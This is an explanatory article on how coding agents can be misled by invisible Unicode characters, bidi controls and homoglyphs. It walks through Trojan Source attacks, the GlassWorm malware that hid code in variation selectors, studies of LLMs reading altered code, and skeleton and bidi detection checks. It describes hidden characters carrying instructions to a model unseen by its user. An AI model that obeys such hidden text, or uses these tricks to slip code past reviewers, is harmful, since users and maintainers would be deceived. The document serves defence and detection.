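# How a coding agent should handle invisible and lookalike characters in code

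## The characters and how they make code misleading

Source code is plain text, and plain text today almost always follows Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems a number called a code point. People write code points as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits, so the Latin letter "a" is U+0061. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 17.0 Release Announcement* (2025) lists 159,801 characters. For version 18.0, whose core specification appeared in September 2026, the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced 172,848.

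Some of these characters are invisible, some change the order in which the text around them appears, and many look exactly like another character. Writers of Persian, Hebrew, Thai and other languages need them, but in a source file they can make a program look as if it does one thing when it does another.

This affects coding agents, which are language models that use tools to read and edit files and run commands for a user. An agent may review code from strangers, change files it did not create, and report to a person who is looking at a screen. If the agent, the person and the machine that runs the code read the same file differently, the agent's report can be wrong in a way the user can't notice.

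### What an editor, a compiler and a model receive

To display code, an editor decodes the stored bytes into code points, applies any control characters, and draws a shape from the chosen font for each character that has one. This loses information because two code points can share a shape, an invisible character has none, and the order on screen can differ from the order in the file (the logical order).

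A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, reads code points in logical order, regardless of how they are drawn on screen. In *Trojan Source* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2023), Boucher and Anderson point out that compilers typically do not apply formatting controls before they parse the code. Their attack exploits the resulting difference between the drawn text and the parsed text.

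A language model receives a third version of the text, a sequence of integer IDs. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes, and gives each token an ID. Different tokenizers cut the same string differently, and some alter the text before cutting it. For *TokSuite* (2025), Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, training data mix and starting values, varying only the tokenizer. They tested the models on about 5,000 questions with realistic changes to the text, such as a Latin "a" replaced by the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. The models did poorly with every tokenizer when the text used Unicode styling such as enclosed letters. One of these, XGLM's tokenizer, converts styled characters to plain ones at the start, so the model never receives the originals.

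These were research models of about one billion parameters, answering general-knowledge, arithmetic and science questions. The results are weak evidence of how often a current coding agent misses a strange character in code, but they show that the tokenizer can change what reaches the model. A programming language also has its own tokens (names, operators, brackets), and *TokDrift* (2025) reports that the pieces a model receives often differ from them. This mismatch affected all nine code models in that study, and it persisted in larger models.

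A model can therefore be better or worse placed than a human reviewer to detect these characters. If the tokenizer gives the Cyrillic "a" a different token from the Latin one, the model's input contains a difference that a reviewer can't see on screen. If the tokenizer merges the two forms, or replaces a rare character with a generic "unknown" token, that information is lost before the text reaches the model.

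### The kinds of character

Five kinds of hidden or lookalike characters matter here. Each has a legitimate purpose, and the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains the purposes of the four invisible kinds.

| Kind | One example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Bidi control | U+200F, right-to-left mark | Settles the direction of text that mixes, say, Hebrew and English |
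| Zero-width character | U+200C, zero width non-joiner | Keeps two letters from joining, as Persian spelling sometimes requires |
| Variation selector | U+FE0F, variation selector-16 | Selects the emoji form of the character before it |
| Tag character | U+E007F, cancel tag | Ends the tag sequence inside some flag emoji |
| Homoglyph | U+0430, Cyrillic small letter a | Writes Russian and other languages; looks the same as Latin "a" |

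"Bidi" is short for bidirectional. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers and English words inside them run from left to right, so software lays out mixed lines using a set of rules called the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm. The algorithm handles most text correctly by itself, and the twelve bidi controls are for the cases it gets wrong. Three of them are single marks, such as the one in the table. The other nine open or close a stretch of text with its own direction. They normally come in pairs, which careless cutting and pasting can break. Their effect stops at the end of the paragraph, which in code usually means the end of the line.

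Zero-width characters all take up no space, but they serve different purposes. The zero width space, U+200B, marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. The word joiner, U+2060, prevents a line break. U+FEFF at the very start of a file is usually a byte order mark, which tells software how to decode the bytes, and some programs add one automatically.

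Variation selectors change how the preceding character looks, but only in combinations that the Unicode Consortium lists. In any other combination they have no visible effect, so a reader can't see a stray one after a letter in a variable name.

The 97 tag characters are invisible and mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. They were originally meant to label the language of a passage of text. The Unicode Consortium deprecated them in version 5.1 because the scheme was complicated and unnecessary, then restored all but one in versions 8.0 and 9.0 for use in emoji. They can also spell out instructions that a model receives but its user doesn't see.

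Unlike all of these, homoglyphs are visible, and most are ordinary letters. Unicode calls such characters confusable. *Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023) gives the example of a web address that seems to read "paypal.com" but has a Cyrillic letter in place of the first "a". The Consortium began work on deceptive web addresses like this in 2004. Letters can also look like punctuation. U+01C3, a letter for a click consonant, looks identical to an exclamation mark. A capital "I" and a small "l" are easy to confuse in some fonts but easy to tell apart in most fonts that programmers use.

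### Where the character sits, and what normalization does

The same character can have very different effects in an identifier, a string literal, and a comment. An identifier is the name of something in the program, such as a variable or a function. A string literal is quoted text that the program handles as data, such as a message to print. A comment is a note for human readers, which the compiler skips. A homoglyph in an identifier creates a second name, but in a comment it usually doesn't change what the program does.

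Normalization converts text to a standard form so that software can recognise two spellings of the same thing as equal. The NFC form unifies canonical equivalents. For example, it converts an "e" followed by a combining accent into the single code point "é". The NFKC form does the same and also replaces stylistic variants, such as bold or circled letters, with plain ones. Neither form merges homoglyphs from different scripts, so Latin "A", Greek capital alpha and Cyrillic "А" remain three separate characters.

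Languages differ in which normalization form they apply, if any. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), published as Unicode Technical Standard #55 (UTS #55), recommends comparing identifiers under NFC in case-sensitive languages and under NFKC in case-insensitive ones. It also says that languages should not silently normalize the contents of string literals.

A program can break when its language starts normalizing variable names. In one example with French variable names, two counters have names that look the same, but one writes "é" as a single code point and the other as two. Without normalization, these are separate variables, and the program correctly counts the printed lines for each document and in total. With normalization, they become one variable. The program still compiles, but it reports a grand total of zero and twice the true number for every document. NFKC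 normalization can also mislead readers because it treats some characters that look different as the same. In Python, an ornamental "r" and a plain "r" are the same variable, so in another example, a function that appears to return a vector returns a single number.

### The Unicode standard for source code

UTS #55 began as a response to Trojan Source, which became public in November 2021. In January 2022, *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) proposed a working group on the problem. Davis and colleagues noted that the controls had been in Unicode since its first version in 1991 and that the Consortium had long published warnings about confusable characters. A few tools, including the Rust compiler, had acted on those warnings. But the material was written for specialists, and Davis and colleagues conceded that developers of compilers and editors could not be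 expected to find it and work out how it applied to them. The group formed in February 2022 and the finished document appeared in September 2023, according to *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy, 2023), a conference talk on the standard.

The standard gives guidance to designers of programming languages and developers of editors, review tools and linters (programs that check code for likely mistakes). It covers source code spoofing, where two lines that differ in the file look the same, or confusingly similar, on screen. Someone can do this on purpose to get bad code past a reviewer, but it also happens by accident and may mislead the code's own author.

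Davis sorts the cases into confusable characters, bidirectional reordering and line breaks. The line-break cases involve characters outside the five kinds above. An editor may show a line break where a C compiler does not recognise one. The reviewer then sees a comment with a line of code below it that checks for a missing value, but the compiler treats both lines as a single comment and ignores the check.

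**The loop that clears a diagonal.** UTS #55 gives an example of a short C function meant to set every cell of a table of numbers to zero. An outer loop goes through the rows with a counter named "i", and an inner loop goes through the columns of each row with a counter that also appears to be named "i". Reusing the name is unusual style, but C permits it. The new "i" would hide the old one inside the inner loop, and the function would work.

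The inner counter's name is the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, but the instruction that writes the zero uses the Latin one, so the inner counter never affects which cell is cleared. The function repeatedly writes a zero to column 0 in row 0, to column 1 in row 1, and so on. In a three-by-three table, it performs nine writes but clears only the three cells on the diagonal. If the table has more rows than columns, the later writes can land beyond the end of a row, in memory that may belong to something else.

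Both names are valid and the program declares both, so an ordinary compiler reports no error. A reviewer can't find the fault by reading the function, because the editor doesn't show it.

The other example is a C++ statement that prints how many errors a program encountered. On screen, it seems to print "encountered 0 errors" when the count is zero and "encountered errors" otherwise, with an empty string where the number would go. It does the reverse, so a run that hits errors prints "encountered 0 errors".

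The cause is a right-to-left mark inside the string that looks empty. The editor treats the mark as a right-to-left letter. Quotation marks, colons and spaces have no firm direction of their own, so the editor lays out the part of the line around the mark from right to left, and the two strings swap places on screen. The compiler still reads them in the order they have in the file.

Leroy and Davis reject banning bidi controls from source code, partly because reordering can happen without them. They show a loop in the language Ada that appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last. In the file, the two letters are in the opposite order, so the range is empty and the loop never runs. The line contains no invisible characters. The editor displays the plain Hebrew letters in a misleading order because it ignores the structure of the code.

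### Trojan Source

Boucher and Anderson claim that an attacker can write source code that displays as one valid program but is stored as another, so that a human reviewer approves the displayed program and the compiler builds the stored one. Compilers generally reject stray control characters among the instructions but accept them in comments and string literals. The visual effect of a bidi control continues past the end of the comment or string, so a hostile contributor can use one to change the apparent order of the surrounding code.

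"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" describes three ways to make code look different from what it does. In an early return, a return statement looks like part of a comment or string, but it runs and skips the rest of the function. In commenting-out, text that looks like working code, such as a check that the user is an administrator, is inside a comment and never runs. In a stretched string, text that appears to be outside a string literal is part of it, so a comparison between two strings that look equal fails.

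To test the idea, the two researchers wrote small programs in 12 languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Each program looked as if it would print nothing, but when run it printed a message telling the user that they were an administrator. Commenting-out worked cleanly in all 12 languages. Stretched strings worked cleanly in ten, but in Assembly and Solidity they required code that departed from normal style. Early returns were harder to hide because they looked natural only in Python, SQL, Assembly and Solidity. In the other eight languages, they left visual oddities that an attentive reviewer might catch.

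The software also affected what a reviewer would have seen. In October 2021, Visual Studio Code displayed the deceptive version on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, while Sublime Text did not apply the reordering and IntelliJ showed the control characters. These demonstrations used toy programs, so they prove that the attack is possible but not that it is common. Most also used compiler versions from 2021. Rust and the GCC compilers have since added errors or warnings for bidi controls, though the language specifications had not changed when the paper appeared.

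Boucher and Anderson also tried to plant an invisible character in a function name, so that a harmful function would appear to share its name with a trusted one. This mostly failed because nearly every compiler they tested stopped with an error. The exceptions were SQL, zsh scripts and Apple's clang, which gave a warning. For most of these languages, then, an invisible character in a function name is more likely to break the build than to go unnoticed. These errors do not protect against invisible characters in strings and comments. After the disclosure, contributors to open-source projects pointed out that an invisible character can also keep a compiler from recognising the end of a comment, which silently disables the code that follows.

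Homoglyphs in function names worked much better for an attacker. Two functions with visually identical names, one containing a Cyrillic letter, could coexist in 10 of the 12 languages, all except Assembly and Solidity. The result also depended on the compiler. GCC rejected the C and C++ versions that clang accepted, and the Rust compiler built the program but warned about the confusable name. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the website that accompanies the Trojan Source paper, lists the reordering attack as CVE-2021-42574 and the homoglyph attack as CVE-2021-42694 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

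### Four possible responses

UTS #55 divides the work of dealing with these characters among languages, editors and checking tools. A coding agent does some of the work of each, and when it meets such a character it has four responses to choose from, alone or in combination:

- **Flag:** tell the user which character is present, where it is and what it may do.
- **Refuse:** decline a particular action, such as running or merging the file, and say why.
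- **Normalize:** replace or remove characters so that the text takes a standard form.
- **Preserve:** leave the existing characters exactly as they are stored.

The choice is not obvious even for the two worked examples. Replacing the Cyrillic "i" in the C loop with a Latin one makes the program do what it appeared to do, but neither NFC nor NFKC makes that replacement, so someone has to notice the letter first. Deleting the right-to-left mark from the C++ message corrects only the display. The program would still print "encountered 0 errors" after a failed run, and the best clue to how the mistake got past review would be gone. Deleting a zero width non-joiner from a Persian message can misspell a word that was spelled correctly. Harmless invisible characters like that one are common. When Boucher and Anderson had public GitHub commits searched for unclosed bidi controls, 98.8% of the matches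 were false positives.

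## Harmless and harmful uses in real code

A coding agent that works on many projects should expect most invisible characters it finds to be harmless. Many are part of correct spelling in some languages, and others were left by a tool or typed by accident. But some malware hides its code in these characters, and since 2025 security firms have found it in editor extensions, code packages and GitHub repositories.

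### Text that needs these characters

Most Persian letters connect to the next one unless a zero width non-joiner separates them. The Persian for "update" begins with *be-ruz* ("up to date", literally "to day"), which has a non-joiner between its two parts. Without it, the letters connect and spell *Behruz*, a man's name. A tool that strips invisible characters from a Persian program would change the label on its update button, and a developer who can't read Persian probably wouldn't notice. Common verb forms and plurals use the non-joiner too, so the Persian text of a large program can contain thousands of them.

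In Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, the zero width joiner merges letters into a combined form, and the "Sri" in the country's name needs this joiner. Several other South Asian scripts also use joiners to select the right form of a letter.

Emoji use joiners to build one picture out of several. The emoji for a woman who works in technology consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate emoji, a woman and a laptop. The rainbow flag contains a variation selector as well as a joiner. The flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by six tag characters. An agent will find emoji like these in documentation, interface text and test files, even in projects whose developers write only English.

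Hebrew and Arabic text needs direction marks mostly where it meets Latin letters, numbers or punctuation. If a Hebrew sentence ends with "C++", the plus signs appear on the wrong side of the C unless a left-to-right mark follows them. Such marks are common in translation files, which hold the messages a program shows its users. Many of these messages have gaps that the program fills with a name, a number or a file path. A translator can't know which direction that text will run, so the message may need bidi controls around the gap.

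The code itself can be hard to read without direction marks. Leroy and Davis take a line of C# that prints an error message containing two values, and translate the message and one variable name into Hebrew. An editor that treats the line as ordinary text splits the message in two and shows the values in the wrong order. The line still works, but a Hebrew-speaking programmer can't easily read it. Leroy and Davis therefore recommend that languages accept direction marks between the parts of a statement, and that tools remove stray marks and insert the correct ones. In a project that follows this advice, a direction mark in the middle of a statement may come from a formatting tool.

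It may also be a trick. Another of their examples is a line of Rust that appears to shift a number's bits to the right, which would make the number smaller, but actually shifts them to the left. Two right-to-left marks around the operator reverse its appearance.

Whether a byte order mark is useful depends on the program that reads the file. Windows PowerShell 5.1 can misread accented letters in a script that lacks one. On Linux, a byte order mark at the start of a shell script can stop the system from recognising the first line, which names the program that should run it. Joining two files can leave a byte order mark in the middle of the result, where it has no use.

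Software that handles text also needs to be tested on difficult text. Tests for a function that trims spaces or counts characters should include zero-width characters, and tests for a Trojan Source checker should include samples of the attack. Boucher and Anderson published their demonstration programs on GitHub, so an agent could find working examples of every trick in their paper in a repository meant to help defenders.

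Other cases are plain mistakes. Leroy and Davis describe a programmer who wants to name a class "HTTPОтвет", using Latin letters for "HTTP" and the Russian word for "response". The programmer starts the Russian word on the wrong keyboard layout, deletes the letters that look wrong, and switches layouts. The Latin "O" stays because it looks the same as the Russian letter. Later references to the class fail to compile, and the programmer can't see why by looking at the code. The same thing can happen in a project that uses only English names, if someone types a comment in Russian and forgets to switch back.

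### The 2021 search of GitHub

Before making Trojan Source public, Boucher and Anderson checked whether anyone was already using the technique. They wrote a search pattern for bidi controls opened in a comment or string and never closed. GitHub ran it on the public commits it had received from January to mid-October 2021, leaving out markup languages. The search covered more than 1 billion commits and matched 7,444, or fewer than one in 130,000. Those commits led to 2,096 different files that were still public in October 2021.

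False positives made up 98.8% of the results. They included file paths that started with a left-to-right control, malformed strings in right-to-left languages, and message templates for translated software. Boucher and Anderson suspect that developer tools caused most of them by inserting a control to force the direction of some text without closing it.

The other 1.2% resembled Trojan Source, but not all of it was malicious. That is about 25 files or about 90 commits, depending on which the percentage refers to. One case was in Slither, a tool that checks blockchain programs. Slither looks for right-to-left overrides, and its developers had included a sample in which an override swaps two one-letter arguments on screen. Several JavaScript files used bidi controls to make their code hard to read, which can help protect it from copying. Other matches were tools for disguising file extensions.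 In two cases, people who had received the researchers' confidential warning were trying out the attack in public before the agreed date. None of the examples in the paper is a confirmed attack on a software project.

Boucher and Anderson warn against concluding that checks for unclosed controls in compilers, code viewers or repositories would raise many false alarms. They expected the makers of the faulty tools to make them close controls properly as such checks spread. The 98.8% is also a share of the matches, not of all the code searched, and very few harmless commits matched.

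Contributors to Rust separately searched everything ever submitted to crates.io, the language's package registry, and found no evidence of an attack. Both searches are five years old. The GitHub pattern matched only unclosed bidi controls, so it could not have found homoglyphs or the variation selectors that malware authors later used.

### GlassWorm

In October 2025, Koi Security reported malware, which it named GlassWorm, in Visual Studio Code extensions. Most of the extensions were on Open VSX, a registry that the Eclipse Foundation hosts. The malware stole cryptocurrency and developers' credentials, and it gave the attackers remote access to infected computers. They could use the stolen credentials to plant malicious code in more extensions and packages.

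A string that looked blank in an editor held a long run of invisible characters that encoded a program. A decoder, written in ordinary code, turned the characters back into that program so that it could run. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* describes one such string of 6,492 characters. Both that report and SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* (2026) identify the characters as variation selectors. Many editors and code-hosting sites had added warnings after Trojan Source, but Endor Labs found that common tools still did not show these characters.

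Sources disagree about how many people the first wave reached. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports more than 10,700 downloads of the seven extensions compromised on 17 October. Techzine reports about 35,800 installations in total. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) says 35,800 overstates the number of affected users because bots and other tricks inflated the download count. The foundation also disputes the word "worm" because the malware did not spread by itself, although it stole credentials that attackers could use to go further.

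The foundation considered the incident closed as of 21 October. On 6 November, Koi Security (2025) detected more infected extensions that used the same hiding method and some of the same servers. Koi also got into one of the attackers' servers and found a partial list of victims, including a government body in the Middle East.

By then the campaign had reached GitHub. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) traces the technique to packages that Makari's firm, Aikido, found in March 2025 on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. Aikido reported compromised GitHub repositories in October 2025 and a much larger wave in March 2026, which also reached npm and Microsoft's extension marketplace. One of the repositories belonged to the organisation behind OpenCode, a coding agent.

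The commits in the March wave looked like routine maintenance. The attackers surrounded the hidden code with small bug fixes, documentation edits and new version numbers, styled to suit each project. Makari doubts that anyone could have written so many tailored changes by hand, and suggests that the attackers used AI or adapted earlier commits.

OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* connects Aikido's findings with reports from the firms Socket and Step Security. The malware in all three reports took its instructions from the same blockchain account. OpenSourceMalware puts the combined total at more than 433 repositories, packages and extensions. Nearly half are Python repositories in which the attackers scrambled the code into unreadable text without using invisible characters.

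In April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that Socket had found more extensions, most of them apparently harmless copies of real ones that the attackers could make malicious with a later update. On 26 May, Google, the Shadowserver Foundation and the security firm CrowdStrike cut all four channels the operators used to control infected machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), those machines can no longer receive instructions. But in October 2026 Boychenko (2026), in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, reported malicious colour themes for Visual Studio Code that had thousands of installs and that Socket linked to GlassWorm.

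| Date of report | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Koi Security | 13 extensions on Open VSX and one on Microsoft's marketplace |
| November 2025 | Koi Security | Three more Open VSX extensions, with about 10,000 downloads |
| March 2026 | Aikido, in Makari | At least 151 GitHub repositories containing the decoder |
| March 2026 | Step Security, in OpenSourceMalware | More than 200 Python repositories, with code hidden by other means |
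| March 2026 | Socket, in OpenSourceMalware | 72 extensions on Open VSX |
| April 2026 | Socket, in The Hacker News | 73 cloned extensions, six of them confirmed as malicious |
| May 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 300 GitHub repositories altered with stolen credentials |
| October 2026 | Socket, in Boychenko | Two malicious themes |

These counts can't be added together, because CrowdStrike's repositories probably include many that Aikido or Step Security had already counted. A link to GlassWorm also doesn't prove that a file contains invisible characters, as the Python repositories show. Aikido's 151 is the best available count of code hidden this way on GitHub, because Aikido searched for the decoder. It is a minimum, since many affected repositories had disappeared before the search. Koi calls its 10,000 downloads "infections", but the Eclipse Foundation's objection to the earlier download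 count may apply to that figure too.

### Telling the cases apart

Harmless and harmful uses differ in the writing system of the surrounding text, where the character appears, how many such characters there are, and what the nearby code does. These clues come from a small number of published examples, and each can mislead.

The surrounding script is a clue to whether an invisible character is harmless. A non-joiner is normal between two Persian letters but has no obvious purpose between two Latin letters in a variable name. A variation selector is normal after an emoji, but GlassWorm's selectors followed one another in a string with no visible text. Script is a weaker clue for homoglyphs, because some programmers mix alphabets on purpose. "HTTPОтвет" is a reasonable name for a class in a Russian project, and the version with a stray Latin "O" mixes the same two alphabets.

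A character's location helps show whether it is harmless. A byte order mark is normal at the start of a file but suspicious in the middle of a name. Direction marks are more likely to be legitimate in a Hebrew translation file than in a function that checks passwords. Strings and comments are harder to judge, because they often contain ordinary Persian or Hebrew text but are also where Trojan Source attacks hide. Even a file that never runs can be unsafe, since an agent may read hidden text in it as instructions.

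The length of an unbroken run of invisible characters is more informative than the total for the file. A Persian translation file may contain thousands of non-joiners, but they normally occur one at a time between visible letters. The Scottish flag needs six invisible characters in a row. No writing system or emoji needs 6,492, so a run of that length almost certainly stores hidden data. A small number is much weaker evidence that the code is harmless, because a single Cyrillic letter is enough to create a second, lookalike variable, and a few bidi controls can make a security check look active when it is inside a comment.

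**Surrounding code.** In the GlassWorm cases, the strongest clue was visible code that decoded a seemingly empty string and ran the result, which ordinary programs have no reason to do. An agent that reads only the changed lines may miss this, because in the extension that Endor Labs examined, the decoder was in a separate file. The rest of the commit is a poor guide to whether it is safe, because the attackers chose the harmless changes to look normal.

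Surrounding code can also show that a suspicious character is harmless. The override in Slither's sample is in code written in Latin letters and makes two arguments appear in the wrong order, as an attacker's would. It is harmless because the file exists to demonstrate the problem, and an agent that removed the override would destroy the demonstration.

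## Detecting the characters

A coding agent can detect strange characters far more reliably by running a small program that lists the code points in the file than by relying on the model to notice them while reading. The program reads the stored characters, gives the same answer every time, and reports the exact line and column. The model works from tokens, which may already have lost the information needed to spot the character.

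### What models notice by themselves

The main controlled study on code, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, December 2024), tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4o, all now obsolete. It used 300 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, each with a description and a JavaScript solution. Each model had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the code matched the description. The correct answer was always "Yes", because the study measured whether a model could read altered code as a person would see it.

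Wen and colleagues altered the solutions in four ways. They reordered text with a bidi control, added zero width non-joiners, used backspace characters to hide extra letters (deletions), and replaced letters with homoglyphs. They applied each alteration at five strengths, from 20% to 100% of the characters it could affect, which made 1,500 prompts per category for each model. The table shows how many times each model answered "Yes".

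| Alteration | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Reordering | 656 | 496 | 12 |
| Invisible characters | 819 | 866 | 15 |
| Deletions | 510 | 287 | 14 |
| Homoglyphs | 1,064 | 1,038 | 10 |

The GPT-3.5 models mostly got worse as the alterations increased. With deletions, the older model fell from 60% correct at the lowest strength to 15% at the highest. Homoglyphs had the least effect, partly because many characters have no homoglyph and so stayed unchanged.

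GPT-4o answered "No" almost every time, even at the lowest strength. Wen and colleagues conclude that it detected the special characters and refused to approve the code, but they concede that their design can't show why it answered "No". The model may instead have been unable to read the code, or may have correctly judged the stored version to be broken. The perfect scores on unaltered code also prove little, since a model that always answered "Yes" would have earned them.

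Even the weakest alteration in the study changed a fifth of the eligible characters, but an attacker may need to change only one. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model would notice a single Cyrillic letter in a long file.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment on code with newer models, but several later studies test related abilities. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school maths problems filled with variation selectors. With one selector after every character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three selectors after every character, their accuracy was 70.6% and 2.2% respectively. In about two thirds of its answers to the one-selector version, Qwen3-30B (with its reasoning mode off) wrote out the problem without the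 selectors, though often with errors.

Some models can therefore understand text despite many invisible characters. This helps with a maths problem but could hurt a code review, because the model may describe the visible text and never mention the invisible characters.

Models recognise some homoglyphs but not others. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to write exam questions that students could read but chatbots could not. Popular models recognised many homoglyphs and treated them as the original characters, so the researchers had to search for ones that the models would miss. They found one for the digit 7 that most of the models did not recognise. A model that recognises a Cyrillic "a" may therefore still miss a rarer character.

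The only test of Trojan Source itself on chatbots is anecdotal. *Trojan War against State-of-the-Art LLMs*, an undated blog post by devansh, describes giving chatbots one program with a hidden early return. ChatGPT and Claude missed it, and Grok found it.

Even a model that notices a character may not be able to say where it is. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on simple letter operations. Several were almost perfect at saying whether a word contained a given letter. But when asked to copy the text between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best model was right 6.75% of the time. Counting letters also became harder as the tokenizer split a word into more tokens. With reasoning off, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens.

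These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the texts contained no hidden characters, so a leading model may do better. But a useful flag has to give the character's location, which a short script can find without error.

The script should list the code points without decoding them into a message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that models rarely followed invisible instructions until they had tools to decode them.

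### Searching for invisible characters

The simplest check goes through a file one code point at a time and reports any on a list of invisible characters. The list is hard to choose. Two of Unicode's character categories, Control and Format, seem to fit. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested all 235 characters in these categories by displaying them in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It kept 130 as invisible, but warned that the result depends on the software and the surrounding text.

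A search of those two categories would also miss variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks, so it would find nothing in GlassWorm's hidden strings. Leroy and Davis instead recommend that editors be able to show every "default ignorable" character, meaning any character that software normally doesn't draw. This group includes joiners, variation selectors, tag characters and bidi controls. It leaves out backspace and other control characters, so a thorough search should cover both this group and the two categories.

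Most matches will be harmless, and published rules can help identify some of these. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), known as UTS #39, allows a zero width non-joiner in an identifier between two letters that would otherwise connect. In South Asian scripts, it allows both the zero width non-joiner and the zero width joiner after a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel.

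These rules accept the non-joiner in the Persian word for "update" but reject one between the "V" and "e" of "Version". They also reject one after a Persian letter that never connects to the next, where it has no effect and is probably a typing mistake. The rules are less useful for Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one case, because most of the other Tamil sequences they allow look the same with or without it.

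### Direction controls that affect other tokens

A check for bidi controls can ignore those whose effect stays inside one string or comment. Leroy and Davis suggest a warning when the effect extends into another token of the programming language. Such a check has three steps:

1. Split each line into tokens, following the rules of the language.
2. Within each token, match every control that opens a stretch of text with the control that closes it.
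3. Report any stretch that is still open when the token ends and more code follows on the line.

A check for unclosed bidirectional controls finds those used in Trojan Source attacks and accepts a Hebrew phrase whose control is properly closed. A comment that runs to the end of the line needs no closing control, because the control's effect stops there.

The check misses the C++ statement that prints "encountered 0 errors" after a failed run, because that trick uses a right-to-left mark, a single character that doesn't need closing. The check also misses the Ada loop through the Hebrew alphabet, which contains no controls.

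Leroy and Davis recommend a tool for tidying direction marks that handles these cases. It removes any direction marks between tokens, then adds a left-to-right mark after each token that could otherwise make the next one display out of order. If it can't add a mark without changing the program, it reports an error. Running it a second time changes nothing, so a project can require every file to be run through it, as many projects require a standard code format. The tool works only in languages that allow direction marks between tokens.

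A comment can mislead readers even without direction control characters. In Java and C, an asterisk and a slash end a block comment. If a comment contains a lookalike of that pair, a reader may mistake the text after the lookalike for working code. Leroy and Davis recommend warning about these lookalikes. They advise against a similar check for strings, because strings often contain curly quotation marks, which look like the straight ones that end a string.

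### Comparing names by their skeletons

A homoglyph in a name needs a different check, because the character itself may be ordinary. The Cyrillic "i" in the loop that clears a diagonal is misleading only because the same function also uses a Latin "i". The check therefore has to compare names with each other.

UTS #39 does this by reducing each name to a "skeleton", in which characters that look alike become the same character. For code that runs from left to right, the steps are:

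1. Put the characters in the order in which they would appear on screen, and swap any mirrored symbols such as brackets. A name without right-to-left characters can skip this step.
2. Split accented letters into a base letter and an accent.
3. Remove the default ignorable characters.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, using a table that the Unicode Consortium publishes. The Cyrillic letter that looks like "c" becomes a Latin "c", "œ" becomes "o" and "e", and the digit 1 becomes a small "l".
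5. Split accented letters again, in case step 4 produced any.

Two names are confusable if and only if they have the same skeleton. Both counters in the loop have the skeleton "i", so the check reports them. A tool can compute each skeleton once and group the names that share one, which avoids comparing every pair. It should also compare names against the language's reserved words, and leave out names that the language already treats as identical.

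The skeleton is only for comparison. An agent that wrote skeletons back into a file would turn every 1 in a name into an "l". Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so a tool must recompute any it has stored.

The method produces some false alarms. "l" and "1" have the same skeleton, although many programming fonts make them easy to tell apart. Step 3 also removes the non-joiner from the Persian word for "up to date", which gives it the same skeleton as the name Behruz, although the two look different on screen. A program that used both words as variable names would trigger an unnecessary warning.

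### Looking for mixed scripts in part of a name

Another check looks for mixed writing systems in each name by itself. Applied to whole names, it would flag HTTPЗапрос, which combines "HTTP" with the Russian word for "request". This is a sensible name in a Russian web server, since technical terms often stay in Latin letters, and a reader can see where one script stops and the other starts.

Leroy and Davis therefore split names into chunks at boundaries that a reader can see. A chunk can end at an underscore, between a lowercase letter and a capital, or just before a capital followed by a lowercase letter. HTTPЗапрос becomes "HTTP" and "Запрос", each in one script. In the class name from the programmer who forgot to switch keyboards, the second chunk has a Latin "O" followed by four Cyrillic letters, so the check reports it.

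A mixed chunk counts as confusing only if it could be mistaken for a word written entirely in one of its scripts. The Russian chunk with the Latin "O" is confusing because it looks exactly like the all-Cyrillic word for "response". "Δt", a common name for a time step, mixes Greek and Latin but is allowed, because "Δ" doesn't look like a Latin letter and "t" doesn't look like a Greek one. The check also allows some common combinations of scripts, such as Latin with Japanese.

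The simpler method of highlighting every letter that resembles a Latin one would highlight part of nearly every Russian word. In "Запрос", for example, at least four of the six letters resemble Latin ones. Leroy and Davis call the false positive rate unacceptable and expect people who write in non-Latin scripts to turn the highlighting off. These people would then lose a warning they need, because they often switch keyboard layouts and so are the most likely to type a lookalike by accident.

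### An example in two files

The results of a skeleton comparison depend on which names it includes. UTS #55 describes three types of check. Type I compares names within one file, and type II compares names across all the files of a project. Type III compares two names only where the program could use both, and it includes names from outside libraries.

The standard's example is a C program in two files. The first, "bad_stdlib.c", defines two functions whose names look like "isspace" and "exp" from C's standard library but are written entirely in Cyrillic. The functions' arguments have Latin names, including "c". The second file, "main.c", calls the real "isspace" and has two variables that look like "c", one Cyrillic and one Latin.

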